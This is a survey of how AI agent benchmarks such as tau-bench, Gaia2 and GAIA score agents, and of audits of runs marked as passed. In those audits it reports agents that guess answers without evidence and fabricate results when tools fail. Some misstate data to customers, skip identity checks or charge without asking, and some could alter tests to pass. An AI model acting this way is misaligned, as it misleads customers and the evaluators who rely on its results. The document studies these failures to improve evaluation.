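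Another version of the test had no customer. The agent received a written ticket and had to fix the same faults by controlling the phone itself. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower in the ordinary version than in this one, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. The faults and repairs were the same in both versions, so many of the failures in the ordinary version came from having to work through the customer.

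The comparison is imperfect because the ticket states the criteria for success, which a customer may not mention. Simulated customers also make mistakes, but people who checked 50 telephone-company conversations found only three in which the customer's error made success impossible, probably too few to explain a drop of 18 points. Agents working alone still struggled with long tasks. Their advantage over the ordinary version shrank from between 30 and 40 points to less than 20 as the number of required actions grew, and success in the ordinary version was close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

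In March 2026, Sierra released tau3-bench, which adds a banking setting and spoken conversations. In the banking tasks, the agent has to search a large collection of company documents before it can act. Sierra argues that benchmarks usually test finding information or taking action, but rarely both.

### An environment that doesn't wait

In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), unlike in tau-bench, time keeps passing while the agent thinks. Two of the paper's authors, Grégoire Mialon and Thomas Scialom, also co-wrote the original GAIA. *Gaia2* replaces GAIA's read-only web questions with tasks on a simulated smartphone that has 12 apps and 101 tools. The apps include email, a calendar, shopping and taxis. The phone has ten versions, each containing the invented messages, contacts and appointments of a different owner.

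The underlying platform, described in *ARE* (2025), treats everything that happens as an event. A friend may reply to a message, or a taxi may cancel, whether or not the agent is ready. If the model takes 40 seconds to choose an action, 40 seconds pass on the simulated phone. When the agent decides to wait, the simulation skips ahead to the next event, so long waits don't slow the test.

Gaia2 has 800 original scenarios, 160 in each of five categories:

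- **Search.** In which city do most of my friends live?
- **Execution.** Add one year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger.
- **Ambiguity.** Schedule yoga at 6 p.m. on six days, and ask me if there are conflicts.
- **Adaptability.** Arrange to view a property with a friend, and change the plan if she suggests another property or time.
- **Time.** Ask my colleagues who is ordering the taxi, and order one if nobody replies within three minutes.

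Another 160 scenarios, called Noise, reuse tasks from the five categories but make tools fail at random, change how some tools work and add irrelevant events such as spam. A further 160 replace the apps with other agents, which the main agent has to instruct.

Every scenario has a reference solution, a graph of the required write actions and the dependencies between them. A verifier program compares the agent's write actions with this graph. It ignores read actions, so an agent isn't penalized for extra searches. The verifier agreed with human graders on 98% of 450 runs.

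### A party that moves to Saturday

*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful run of one Adaptability scenario by Claude Sonnet 5. The agent puts four product variants in a shopping cart, creates a party in the calendar, asks a friend, Kaida, to confirm, and reports to the user. One second after the report, Kaida replies that she wants only items under $13 and a party on Saturday. At the same moment, a third person emails to repeat the request, as a distraction. About 33 seconds later, the agent starts to act on Kaida's reply. It removes three items, moves the party to Saturday, pays for what is left and tells the user the total.

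The reference solution has 14 write actions, counting the messages. As the ARE paper describes it, the verifier grades such a run as follows:

1. It counts how often the agent used each write tool and compares the counts with the reference solution. An agent that left one of the expensive items in the cart would fail here.
2. It sorts the reference actions so that each one comes after those it depends on.
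3. It looks for an action by the agent that matches each reference action. Details such as a product's identifier must match exactly, while a language model decides whether the message to Kaida has the right content.
4. It checks the order. The agent may add the four products in any order, but it can't make the changes Kaida wants before she has asked for them.
5. If the scenario sets a time for an action, it checks that the agent acted close enough to that time.
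6. It passes the run only if every reference action has a match.

Sonnet 5 matched all 14. Jung and colleagues ran five models in three harnesses, and only 3 of the 15 combinations passed this scenario.

If the agent had first moved the party to Sunday, noticed the mistake and then moved it to Saturday, it would pass a comparison of final states, because the final calendar would be correct. It would fail Gaia2, because it used the calendar tool one more time than necessary. The ARE paper presents this as an advantage, since getting something right the first time can matter for safety. But Gaia2 therefore gives no credit for repairing a wrong write action. It does test whether agents can recover from failed tools and from plans that go out of date.

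### Search compared with the other categories

Gaia2's Search category is the most similar to the original GAIA, because the only write action it requires is sending a message with the answer. The other categories use the same apps, tools and verifier, so comparing an agent's Search score with its other scores comes fairly close to testing whether its ability to find answers indicates how well it does the other tasks.

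The table below combines four of the 2025 release scores with the newest scores available, which Jung and colleagues published in October 2026. They did not run the Noise scenarios.

| Agent | Search | Execution | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Release scores, 2025** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5 (high) | 79.6% | 69.2% | 51.9% | 40.4% | 0.0% | 35.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 59.8% | 57.9% | 24.2% | 38.1% | 8.1% | 27.7% |
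| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.7% | 39.2% | 18.1% | 17.5% | 7.3% | 20.4% |
| Grok-4 | 57.5% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 15.6% |
| **October 2026** | | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 92.5% | 81.9% | 73.8% | 37.5% | 28.1% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Hermes | 92.5% | 73.8% | 58.8% | 26.9% | 29.4% | – |
| GLM-5.3F in Hermes | 90.0% | 78.1% | 31.2% | 30.0% | 28.8% | – |
| DeepSeek-Flash-Vision in Codex | 94.4% | 86.9% | 57.5% | 33.1% | 34.4% | – |

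The two groups are not strictly comparable because the 2025 runs used one simple harness and ended as soon as the agent failed a turn, whereas Jung and colleagues graded each run after it finished. The five models they tested also don't include the strongest now available. Even so, Search and Execution were the two easiest categories in all 15 combinations, and no combination exceeded 37.5% on Adaptability or 34.4% on Time. Human annotators could solve every scenario, though more slowly than the models.

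Search scores are nevertheless good at ranking agents. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* has scores for 16 model configurations from September 2025. These are the rank correlations between Search and the other categories, calculated from that leaderboard and from the 15 combinations of 2026:

| | Execution | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
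| 2026 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 | – |

These figures probably overstate how much Search scores would help someone choose between similar agents. The 2025 models range from GPT-4o to GPT-5, several appear in more than one version, and the 2026 combinations come from only five models. The Noise scenarios also include some Search tasks, so part of that correlation comes from the shared tasks. But one would expect this pattern if all the categories depend on reading the phone's contents well. Froger and colleagues found that agents that made more tool calls tended to score higher, and according to the slides for *Gaia2*, the strong models read much more before they wrote anything.

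Even when Search scores rank agents well overall, agents with similar Search scores can differ greatly on other tasks. In 2025, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost equal on Search, but Gemini's Execution score was more than four times as high. In the Hermes harness in 2026, Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3F were 2.5 points apart on Search and 27.6 points apart on Ambiguity. The Search gap is about what chance would produce with 160 scenarios, but the Ambiguity gap is far larger. An airline choosing between these two by Search score would have no reason to prefer either, although one was nearly twice as likely to correctly handle an unclear or contradictory request. The results of InteractComp, where agents had to question the user, were consistent with this pattern.

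Part of the gap between Search and the other categories may come from the number of actions each task needs. A Search task needs one correct message, while the party scenario needs 14 correct actions. An agent that gets each action right 93% of the time would pass a one-action task 93% of the time and a 14-action task 36% of the time, which is close to the actual scores for Search and Adaptability. Reacting to events also seems to be difficult in itself, unless the Adaptability scenarios have more faults in their grading. Execution tasks also need long sequences of write actions, and the same agents passed 74% to 87% of them.

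### Thinking too long

The 2025 correlation between Search and Time scores was close to zero. Froger and colleagues explained this by varying GPT-5's reasoning effort. As they raised it from minimal to low to high, the model's Search score rose from 26.2% to 64.2% to 79.6%, while its Time score fell from 5.2% to 2.3% to 0.0%.

When the Time scenarios were rerun without counting the time that models spent generating text, GPT-5 at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore complete about a third of the scenarios, but too slowly to pass. An untimed test of final answers would reward the extra thinking without penalizing the delay. A designer could add a deadline to a question benchmark, but that would measure only speed, not whether an agent can wait three minutes for a reply and then order a taxi.

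The conflict between thinking and punctuality may already be weaker. Search and Time scores rose and fell together in the 2026 results, and the best Time score was 34.4% with the clock running. Some of this improvement probably comes from the change in grading. Under the original rules, a single-turn Time run ends when the agent sends the user its first message. Jung and colleagues found that agents in the Hermes harness failed every such run, even when they went on to finish the task on time. The scores also depend on how quickly each provider's servers respond.

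### Measuring recovery from errors

Gaia2's Noise category is an experiment in which the designers cause the errors. Its tasks come from the five ordinary categories, so an agent's average over those categories is a rough estimate of how it would do without interference. GPT-5 at high effort averaged 48.2% on the ordinary categories and scored 35.4% with noise. The four highest-scoring configurations of 2025 scored 9 to 13 points lower with noise, a drop of about a quarter. The estimate is rough because the reused tasks may be harder or easier than the rest, and because Noise combines failing tools with distractions. According to the slides for *Gaia2*, weaker models tended to give up after a few failed calls.

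*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) tracked individual errors in runs where AI agents controlled robots. Averaged over 12 benchmarks, agents recovered from 37.7% of failed actions within ten further actions and from 63.7% by the end of the run. Of the successful runs, 54.9% contained a failed action, so the success rate alone does not show how often agents recovered from errors.

| Failed actions in the run | Runs that succeeded |
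|---|---|
| None | 85.7% |
| One or two | 72.0% |
| Three or more | 48.5% |

The effect of failed actions on success varied widely between benchmarks. On RoboDojo, agents recovered from 57% of failed actions, but they succeeded in only 34% of runs with one or two failed actions, compared with 63% of runs with none. On Astranomy, they recovered from 63% of failed actions and succeeded in 75% of runs with one or two, compared with 71% of runs with none. The recovery rate in one environment is therefore a poor guide to how much errors will affect success in another.

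The errors in these robot runs arose on their own, which makes the falling success rates hard to interpret. A difficult task causes more failed actions and is also more likely to end in failure, whether or not the agent recovers well. Introducing errors deliberately avoids this problem. For example, an airline could run the same hundred bookings twice, once normally and once with the seat change failing just after the payment. If the number of successful bookings fell from 90 to 60, the fault would explain the difference, apart from chance.

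*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses pairs of this kind. It plants a wrong but valid-looking argument in a tool call, such as a real flight number that belongs to another flight, and compares the run with a clean run of the same task. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) places a program between the agent and its tools. The program can replace words in a tool's response, return an error message or interfere with the timing. In a control setting, it passes everything through unchanged. The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", gives the main finding.

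Faults that produce no error message are especially dangerous. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) compares tools that fail with an error message and tools that fail silently, for instance by returning only part of a result. Agents sometimes made up results even when they received an error message, and a silent failure gives them no such warning. A booking agent that receives half the list of Thursday flights, with no sign that the rest is missing, may wrongly tell the customer that there are none before noon. The same paper reports that in ReliabilityBench (Gupta, 2026), an agent design that reflects on its own mistakes handled combined faults worse than a plain one.

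Other researchers start the agent in a situation that has already gone wrong. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a separate policy disrupts a run until a check confirms that the state is wrong, and the agent then has a limited number of steps to return to a known good state. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) has computer-using agents, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, resume their own failed runs for up to 100 more steps. They see the history but aren't warned that it contains an error. The benchmark separately records whether the agent says that something is wrong and whether it repairs the problem. An airline would want to know both, because an agent that notices a double charge but can't refund it can still call a colleague.

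*SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs with the same planted error can end the same way even though the agents had different chances to notice it. For example, a tool might wrongly report that a seat change succeeded. An agent that later opens the booking can see the old seat, but one whose task never returns it to the booking page can't unless it decides to check. A benchmark that counts both as failures to recover doesn't distinguish missing a visible contradiction from not looking for one.

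A question-answering benchmark could also test some kinds of recovery from errors. A designer could make the search tool fail every fifth time, or return a page with a false date, and count how often the agent still reaches the right answer. This would measure how well the agent recovers when it gets bad information or none, but not how well it recovers from changes to its environment that go wrong.

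### Simulated users, few settings and the harness

All of these tests simplify the world. Of tau-bench's simplifications, the simulated customer affects it most. Barres and colleagues had people check conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. In 13 of 100 airline conversations and 6 of 50 shop conversations, the customer made a mistake that prevented the agent from succeeding.

Such mistakes make the agent look unreliable. With a 13% rate, a perfect agent would score 87% on the airline tasks. Its pass^4 would be $0.87^4$, or about 57%, if the mistakes occurred at random, but would stay at 87% if they always affected the same tasks. The rate is lower for the telephone company because the simulated phone limits what the customer can do. A newer model may also play the customer better. Anyone comparing pass^k scores should still check which model played the customer.

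Agents also tended to do better with a customer described as fairly comfortable with phones than with one described as easily flustered. When Barres and colleagues gave no description, agents did about as badly as with the flustered customer, or worse. Sierra reports that the best voice agent's score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, which was still only about 79% of the level reached in text on the same tasks.

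The range of settings is also narrow. Tau-bench and its successors cover a shop, an airline, a telephone company and a bank, and Gaia2 covers one kind of phone. Gaia2's Time scenarios last no more than five minutes, so they don't test whether an agent will remember on Friday to do something it promised on Monday. Like GAIA, both benchmarks also need tasks with one correct outcome. So an agent fails a Gaia2 task if it sends a message through a different app from the one in the reference solution.

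The harness may be the hardest of these influences to remove. Froger and colleagues found that scores hardly changed when they replaced their simple harness with one that can call several tools at once, and they concluded that the failures came from the models. A wider comparison by Jung and colleagues doesn't support this conclusion. GLM-5.3F averaged 51.6% in Hermes, 44.4% in Claude Code and 32.0% in Codex. Sonnet 5 did best in Claude Code and DeepSeek-Flash-Vision did best in Codex, so no harness was best for every model. On Ambiguity alone, GLM-5.3F's scores ranged from 9.4% to 31.2% across harnesses. An airline that wants to know how this model will handle an unclear request therefore has to test it in the harness its customers will use.

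## Audits of runs that were scored as correct

A run can end with the right answer, or the right entries in a database, even if the agent guessed, broke a rule or misled a customer. To find out how often this happens, researchers have examined the trajectories of runs that passed. There are usually too many for people to read, so in most of these audits a language model reads them and people check some of what it flags.

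### Right answers without the evidence

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. They used GPT-5 to audit 2,184 of those runs, from four of the benchmarks. One of the four, AssistantBench, scores agents by their answers. The agents use a web browser to answer practical questions, such as which eatery still open at 11 p.m. on Wednesdays is closest to a state park in Connecticut.

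GPT-5 flagged 44.7% of the successful AssistantBench runs because the agent had not found all the evidence needed to support its answer. For example, an agent might find the closest bar and state that it has wheelchair access without checking any source. People agreed with 87% of a sample of 49 flags. If that rate holds for the flags on successful runs, about 39% of the successes lacked support, plus any that GPT-5 missed.

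Agents on AssistantBench are instructed not to guess, but the scoring can reward guessing. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents raised their accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of searching. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the instruction more strictly and sometimes lost points by declining to answer even though it had found the information, but an airline might well prefer it to a higher-scoring agent that guesses.

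Agents rarely came across the benchmark's own answers. Kapoor and colleagues report eight cases, all on Hugging Face or arXiv. In the eatery case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read in a published dataset that the answer was McDonald's, noted that the dataset was for testing AI systems, and planned a search to confirm the answer. In the paper's other two examples, the agents did not use what they had found. Unsupported answers were therefore a much bigger problem on AssistantBench than copied ones.

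The same problem occurs on GAIA. In *DeReAct*, Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 read about 1,450 GAIA runs by three models. Without seeing the reference answers, Claude judged whether each run contained complete evidence for the agent's answer and whether the agent admitted to guessing.

| Model | Correct answers: complete evidence | Correct answers: admitted guess | Wrong answers: complete evidence | Wrong answers: admitted guess |
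|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 72.4% | 10.0% | 17.8% | 52.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 7.6% | 33.9% | 40.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 5.6% | 29.8% | 47.0% |

The proof-of-work defence of GAIA depends on how often an agent gives the right answer without completing the steps. This can be roughly estimated from these results and the share of all runs that had complete evidence. When the evidence was incomplete, Qwen was still right about 15% of the time, Sonnet 29% and Opus 32%. Blind guessing is very unlikely to reach these rates on answers like "White; 5876", so in many of these runs the agents had probably found part of the evidence and filled in the rest from memory or inference. A correct GAIA answer is therefore good evidence that the agent did the work, but weaker evidence than the difficulty of guessing would suggest. The estimates rely on a single model to classify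 the evidence as complete or incomplete.

Vohra and colleagues then tried to make agents more careful by adding one component that rejects a final answer unless the run contains enough evidence for it, and another that checks each action before the agent takes it. With Claude Opus 4.5, the share of runs with complete evidence rose from 61.3% to 69.7%, and admitted guesses fell from 21.0% to 15.1%. The GAIA score rose from 61.6% to 62.6%, a difference well within chance. Almost all of the fall in guessing was in runs that ended with a wrong answer, which score zero whether or not the agent guessed. The two agents therefore look equal by GAIA score, although the modified one guessed noticeably less and cost almost three times as much to run.

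Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) relied more on people to check runs in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*. They collected 2,790 runs on GAIA, BrowseComp and XBench, another set of research questions. Two language models flagged possible errors in each run, and two human experts then read the full trajectory and confirmed, corrected or added to them. The experts counted an error only when the agent relied on a mistaken or unsupported claim in a way that affected its path to the answer. They did not count failed searches or mistakes that the agent had corrected.

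By this standard, 36.9% of the successful runs contained an error, compared with 97.3% of the failed ones. In one successful run, the agent had to identify a student's essay about a 19th-century war from clues about the author's later career. It correctly named an essay about the Crimean War, but its chain of evidence did not support the answer.

Wang and colleagues' figures also imply that about 96% of runs without errors ended in the right answer, compared with about 27% of runs with at least one error. Answer scores therefore do reflect how well agents work. An agent that often relied on unsupported claims would usually score badly, though the scores for many of its successful runs would overstate how well it had worked.

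Automatic measures of search quality can also be misleading. *SearchAtlas* (2026) examined 100 runs in which such a measure disagreed with the correctness of the answer. Some agents had answered correctly after long, repetitive searches, and a smaller group had relied on prior knowledge. In one run that ended in a wrong answer, the agent decided without evidence that a question was about Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic, and kept to this despite finding facts that contradicted it. The run still received a high score because its searches were well organised.

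### Reading, writing and communicating

In customer service, an agent can also reach the right result by breaking the company's rules or misinforming the customer. Cao and colleagues developed Procedure-Aware Evaluation to detect such cases and applied it to tau-bench, which mainly checks the final database. They divide an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating. Communicating is separate because a message to the customer can be false without changing the database.

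Four checks compare what the agent saw, said and did:

- **Data and statements.** Did the agent correctly report what its tools returned?
- **Policy and statements.** Did it describe the company's rules correctly?
- **Policy and actions.** Did it follow those rules?
- **Statements and actions.** Did it actually do what it said it did?

Two more checks ask whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every question. Each check $c_j$ is 1 if the run passes it and 0 if not. With $U$ as tau-bench's own verdict, the stricter "gated" score is

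$$U' = U \times c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_6$$

so a single violation turns a pass into a fail. Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on every task in the shop and airline settings.

| Model | Shop: passed | Shop: passed without a violation | Airline: passed | Airline: passed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
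| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation, with GPT-5 at the low end and Mistral at the high end. Mistral fell from second to third in the shop setting, but the order in the airline setting stayed the same. GPT-5 passed 58% of the shop tasks on all four attempts, but only 24% on all four without a violation.

Some of the violations would be serious for an airline. One customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which showed a regular membership, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note that described her as a Gold member. The run passed because GPT-5 had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. In another run, Kimi booked the right flights but told the customer that one left at 5 p.m. when it left at 11 p.m. Kimi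 also switched to a gift card without asking when the customer's chosen form of payment failed.

Other violations were much less serious. For example, Kimi told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified and didn't mention that cabin upgrades are an exception. The gated score counts this as a failure, just as it does when Mistral charges a customer $209 after they agreed to $69. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest weighting violations by risk. Without that weighting, we know that 78% of Mistral's airline successes included at least one violation, but not how many would have harmed a customer.

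The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the three agents. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that it had flagged and confirmed 124. They also checked 150 randomly chosen errors from its reports and confirmed 134. Most of the flags were therefore right, but these checks did not measure how many violations GPT-5 missed. If it tended to overlook its own mistakes, its lead over the other two models would be overstated.

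The manual review also found a run that passed by accident. A simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel or change a ticket, and GPT-5 correctly refused because the policy allowed neither. It then offered a new booking. The customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 could not make the booking. If it had, the run would have failed, because the booking would have changed the database in a way the task's designers had not considered.

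### Counting formal violations

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, found violations in an even larger share of successes, but many of the violations were trivial. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to extract rules from an agent's instructions and predict the steps a task should take. The same model then checks the agent's trajectory against both. They applied the tool to 424 runs on tau2-bench by three models.

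Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score in 58 runs, and 48 of them (83%) contained at least one violation. The most common violation was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn. The instructions forbid this, though a customer might not notice it. It accounted for 449 of the 723 violations the paper counts for Claude and appeared in 128 of Claude's 140 runs, successful or not. GPT-4.1 did it 29 times, and o4-mini never did.

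In one of the perfect runs, a customer with seven reservations wanted to cancel bookings that clashed. Claude found the clashes and cancelled the two flights she chose. AgentPex deducted points for four overly polite or subjective phrases, including a remark that the itinerary "now makes more sense", and for four messages sent together with tool calls. It also flagged Claude for not looking up the reservations again after cancelling them. Checking again would be sensible, since a tool call can fail silently, but this requirement came from the model's predicted plan for the task.

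Even so, some of the rarer violations were serious. In seven cases, o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying the customer's identity. Yet it was the best of the three models at following the required order of steps, averaging 80.6 out of 100, compared with 59.2 for Claude. An airline that only counted violations might choose o4-mini, even though Sharma and colleagues advise against using it where authentication is critical.

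Sharma and colleagues checked only 13 flagged violations by hand, all of one type and all from the telephone-company tasks, and found no false alarms. They also point out that AgentPex may penalise one mistake twice if it breaks overlapping rules, and that developers who are warned about every minor lapse may start ignoring the warnings.

### The argument for reading logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can evaluate agents credibly without analysing their logs. People who rely on a benchmark score usually infer that the agent has the tested capability, that the capability will be useful in practice, and that the agent is safe to deploy. Any of these inferences can be wrong, and a pass or fail result doesn't show which.

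They recommend choosing which inference to test, making sure the logs are complete, checking the judge's labels against human ones, and then comparing how often a behaviour occurs in successes and failures. The last step prevents the common mistake of counting shortcuts that appear almost entirely in failed runs, which can't have inflated the score much. Admissions of guessing appeared in 21% of Claude Opus 4.5's ordinary GAIA runs, but in only 5.6% of those it got right.

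Their main example is the airline part of tau-bench, which they ran with 13 agents. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did worse than less capable ones. They then asked language models whether the runs should have passed, and checked every task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the required actions conflicted with the policy. In eight, the customer's instructions were ambiguous, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading.

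Without these tasks, the agents' average pass^5, the chance of succeeding in all of five attempts, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies an average of about 1.6% on the 25 flawed tasks, so users could learn almost nothing about the agents from half of the test. However, Kirgis and colleagues searched for flaws mainly among tasks that agents had failed, so they were less likely to find flaws that let bad runs pass, such as the one involving the booking that GPT-5 never had a chance to make.

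*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audits 150 zero-scoring runs from five benchmarks, including AssistantBench, and separates real failures by the agent from grading errors and broken tasks.

Logs also show how serious an agent's real failures are. On 13 of the sound airline tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the company's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

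Kapoor and colleagues found similar differences in their own tau-bench logs. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to a customer with a $1,000 budget and used the wrong payment method. In another run, it paid with the wrong credit card and couldn't reverse the charge. GPT-5 also charged the wrong payment method once. A wrong charge would normally fail tau-bench's database check, and Kapoor and colleagues don't present these runs as passes. They argue that a benchmark gives the same zero to an agent that overcharges a customer and to one that does nothing.

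The researchers can't tell from these runs how common such mistakes are in normal use, because the harness contained examples from the test. They discovered this only by analysing the logs, after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and then discarded the scores.

Kirgis and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that better benchmarks would make log analysis unnecessary. They reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as agents improve. The second is that an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. They reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict future behaviour, and a shortcut may stop working when the environment changes. The third is that using language models to read logs doesn't solve the problem, since the models can be wrong too. They reply that spotting a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than completing a long task.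 This may be true of a double charge, but it is less obvious for a judgement such as whether the evidence is complete.

The second objection has some merit when the user wants only a short answer, but the user can't tell which answers the agent checked and which it guessed. Calling log reading "necessary" also seems too strong for a company that only wants to choose between models. In the audit by Cao and colleagues, removing the successes with violations changed the order of the models in one of two settings, and GPT-5 stayed first in both. The case for reading logs is much stronger when a company has to decide what an agent may do without supervision.

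### How far these findings apply to question answering

The highest violation rates come from tau-bench and tau2-bench, which mainly score the final state. These rates are evidence against scoring only the outcome of a run, and moving from questions to interactive tasks doesn't remove the problem. Coding benchmarks also have this problem. *AgentLens* (2026) uses the term "Lucky Passes" for coding runs that pass the tests despite a poor process. Vohra and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder-480B had tested its work appropriately in only 8.1% of its successful SWE-bench Verified runs, compared with 84.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

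The audits of GAIA, BrowseComp and AssistantBench show that answer scoring has the same weakness. We can't tell whether the weakness is smaller there than on tau2-bench, because nobody has applied one standard to both kinds of benchmark. Wang and colleagues found errors in 36.9% of successful research runs, but counted only errors that affected the path to the answer. Sharma and colleagues, who found errors in 83% of Claude's perfect runs on tau2-bench, counted excessive politeness as an error.

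Answer scoring is in some respects stricter than checking the database. Kimi booked the right flights but told the customer the wrong departure time, and the run still passed a database check. A question benchmark that asked when the flight left would have marked the answer wrong. In the airline runs that Cao and colleagues reviewed, false statements about data or policy made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 55% of Mistral's and 65% of Kimi's. A benchmark could catch many of these by checking the agent's statements as well as the database. Tau-bench already does this for some facts, but only those its designers chose in advance.

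The remaining violations mostly involve actions that a read-only benchmark doesn't allow. Of the four comparisons between what an agent saw, said and did, only the comparison of the data it saw with the statements it made applies fully to GAIA. A GAIA run can therefore appear free of violations either because the agent was careful or because it had no chance to do damage.

An audit of GAIA runs can still reveal habits that would be dangerous in other tasks. An agent that states a number without checking it in a research task might also charge a customer a fare without checking it. The habit clearly varies between models, since Qwen3-Coder-480B admitted to guessing in 37.6% of its GAIA runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 21.0%. But none of these audits tested whether the agents that guess most in research also make the most unchecked changes in customer service, which would require auditing the same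 agents on both kinds of task.

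## Whether interactive and trajectory scoring measure better

Researchers who find short answers inadequate usually propose testing agents in environments that the agents can change, or grading their trajectories. Both methods need tasks that only a capable agent can complete and graders that detect success. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turns these requirements into an Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten popular benchmarks.

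A benchmark has task validity if an agent can complete each task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to test. A booking test in which the right flight is always listed first lacks task validity, because an agent can pass by picking the first flight. A benchmark has outcome validity if it reports success when, and only when, the agent has completed the task. If the task is to move a customer to a Thursday flight, a grading program that checks only whether anyone now has a seat on that flight lacks outcome validity, because it would pass an agent that moved the wrong customer. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

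### Agents that pass by doing nothing

The clearest case is tau-bench. In 38% of its original airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that returns only empty responses passes all of these tasks, so it scores 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scores 35%. On the shop tasks, an agent that does nothing scores only 6%.

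The tasks are sensible, since refusing improper requests is part of the job, but the final state is the same whether the agent read the rules and refused or did nothing. If a question benchmark asked whether the policy allows the change, an agent that gave no answer would score zero, although one that always answered "no" would still pass. Readers of multiple-choice results know that guessing among four options earns 25%. Tau-bench scores would likewise be easier to interpret alongside the score of an agent that does nothing, and Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing such baselines.

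They also measured the effect of flaws in other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What agents do | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Paid software jobs | Agents can alter the tests | An agent could score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics processors | Test inputs vary too little | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Operate a desktop computer | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |
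| WebArena | Use websites | Grading accepts irrelevant text and some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |

Cybench passed every check of task and outcome validity, and it scores agents by their answers. Agents work on security exercises in a prepared computer system and submit a secret string that is too complex to guess, so the benchmark combines acting on an environment with a short, checkable answer. The validity result deserves some caution because Cybench's lead author also worked on the checklist. Cybench also has no protection against models learning the answers in training. Under the checklist, this is a weakness in reporting, so it doesn't affect the task validity result, even though memorised answers were one of the main problems with BrowseComp.

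In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks for shortcuts that the agents had encountered. In 66.7% of tasks on AutoLab, which include designing algorithms, they found evidence that agents could raise their scores without the intended ability. They argue that a more realistic environment gives an agent more information and more control, so benchmark designers have more to verify. But returning to questions wouldn't remove the problem, because they found similar evidence in 67.0% of runs on Frontier Science, a set of science questions.

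### Comparing graders with people

Even a well-designed task needs a grader that can tell whether the agent succeeded. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, graded 2,160 runs on tau2-bench in four ways. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had attempted 90 airline and shop tasks, in some cases with extra safeguards. The four graders were:

- **Tau2-bench's own score**, which compares the final database and the agent's actions with a reference.
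- **A model judge**, GPT-4.1 mini, which reads the conversation and the tool calls.
- **The same judge with the company's policy** added to its instructions.
- **A commitment check**, a simple program that compares whether the task called for a change to the data with whether the agent made one.

When the model judge graded the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with tau2-bench's score on only 56.2% of runs, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that tau2-bench scored as failures. Caban warns against treating this kind of consistency as validity, since graders can agree perfectly about a distorted signal.

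To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 runs without seeing any grader's verdict. They judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and made the right decision about changing data. The table shows how often each grader agreed with their final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 runs.

| Grader | Task | Policy | Decision to change data | All three |
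|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-bench's own score | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| Model judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 49.6% |
| Model judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 52.1% |
| Commitment check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 66.4% |
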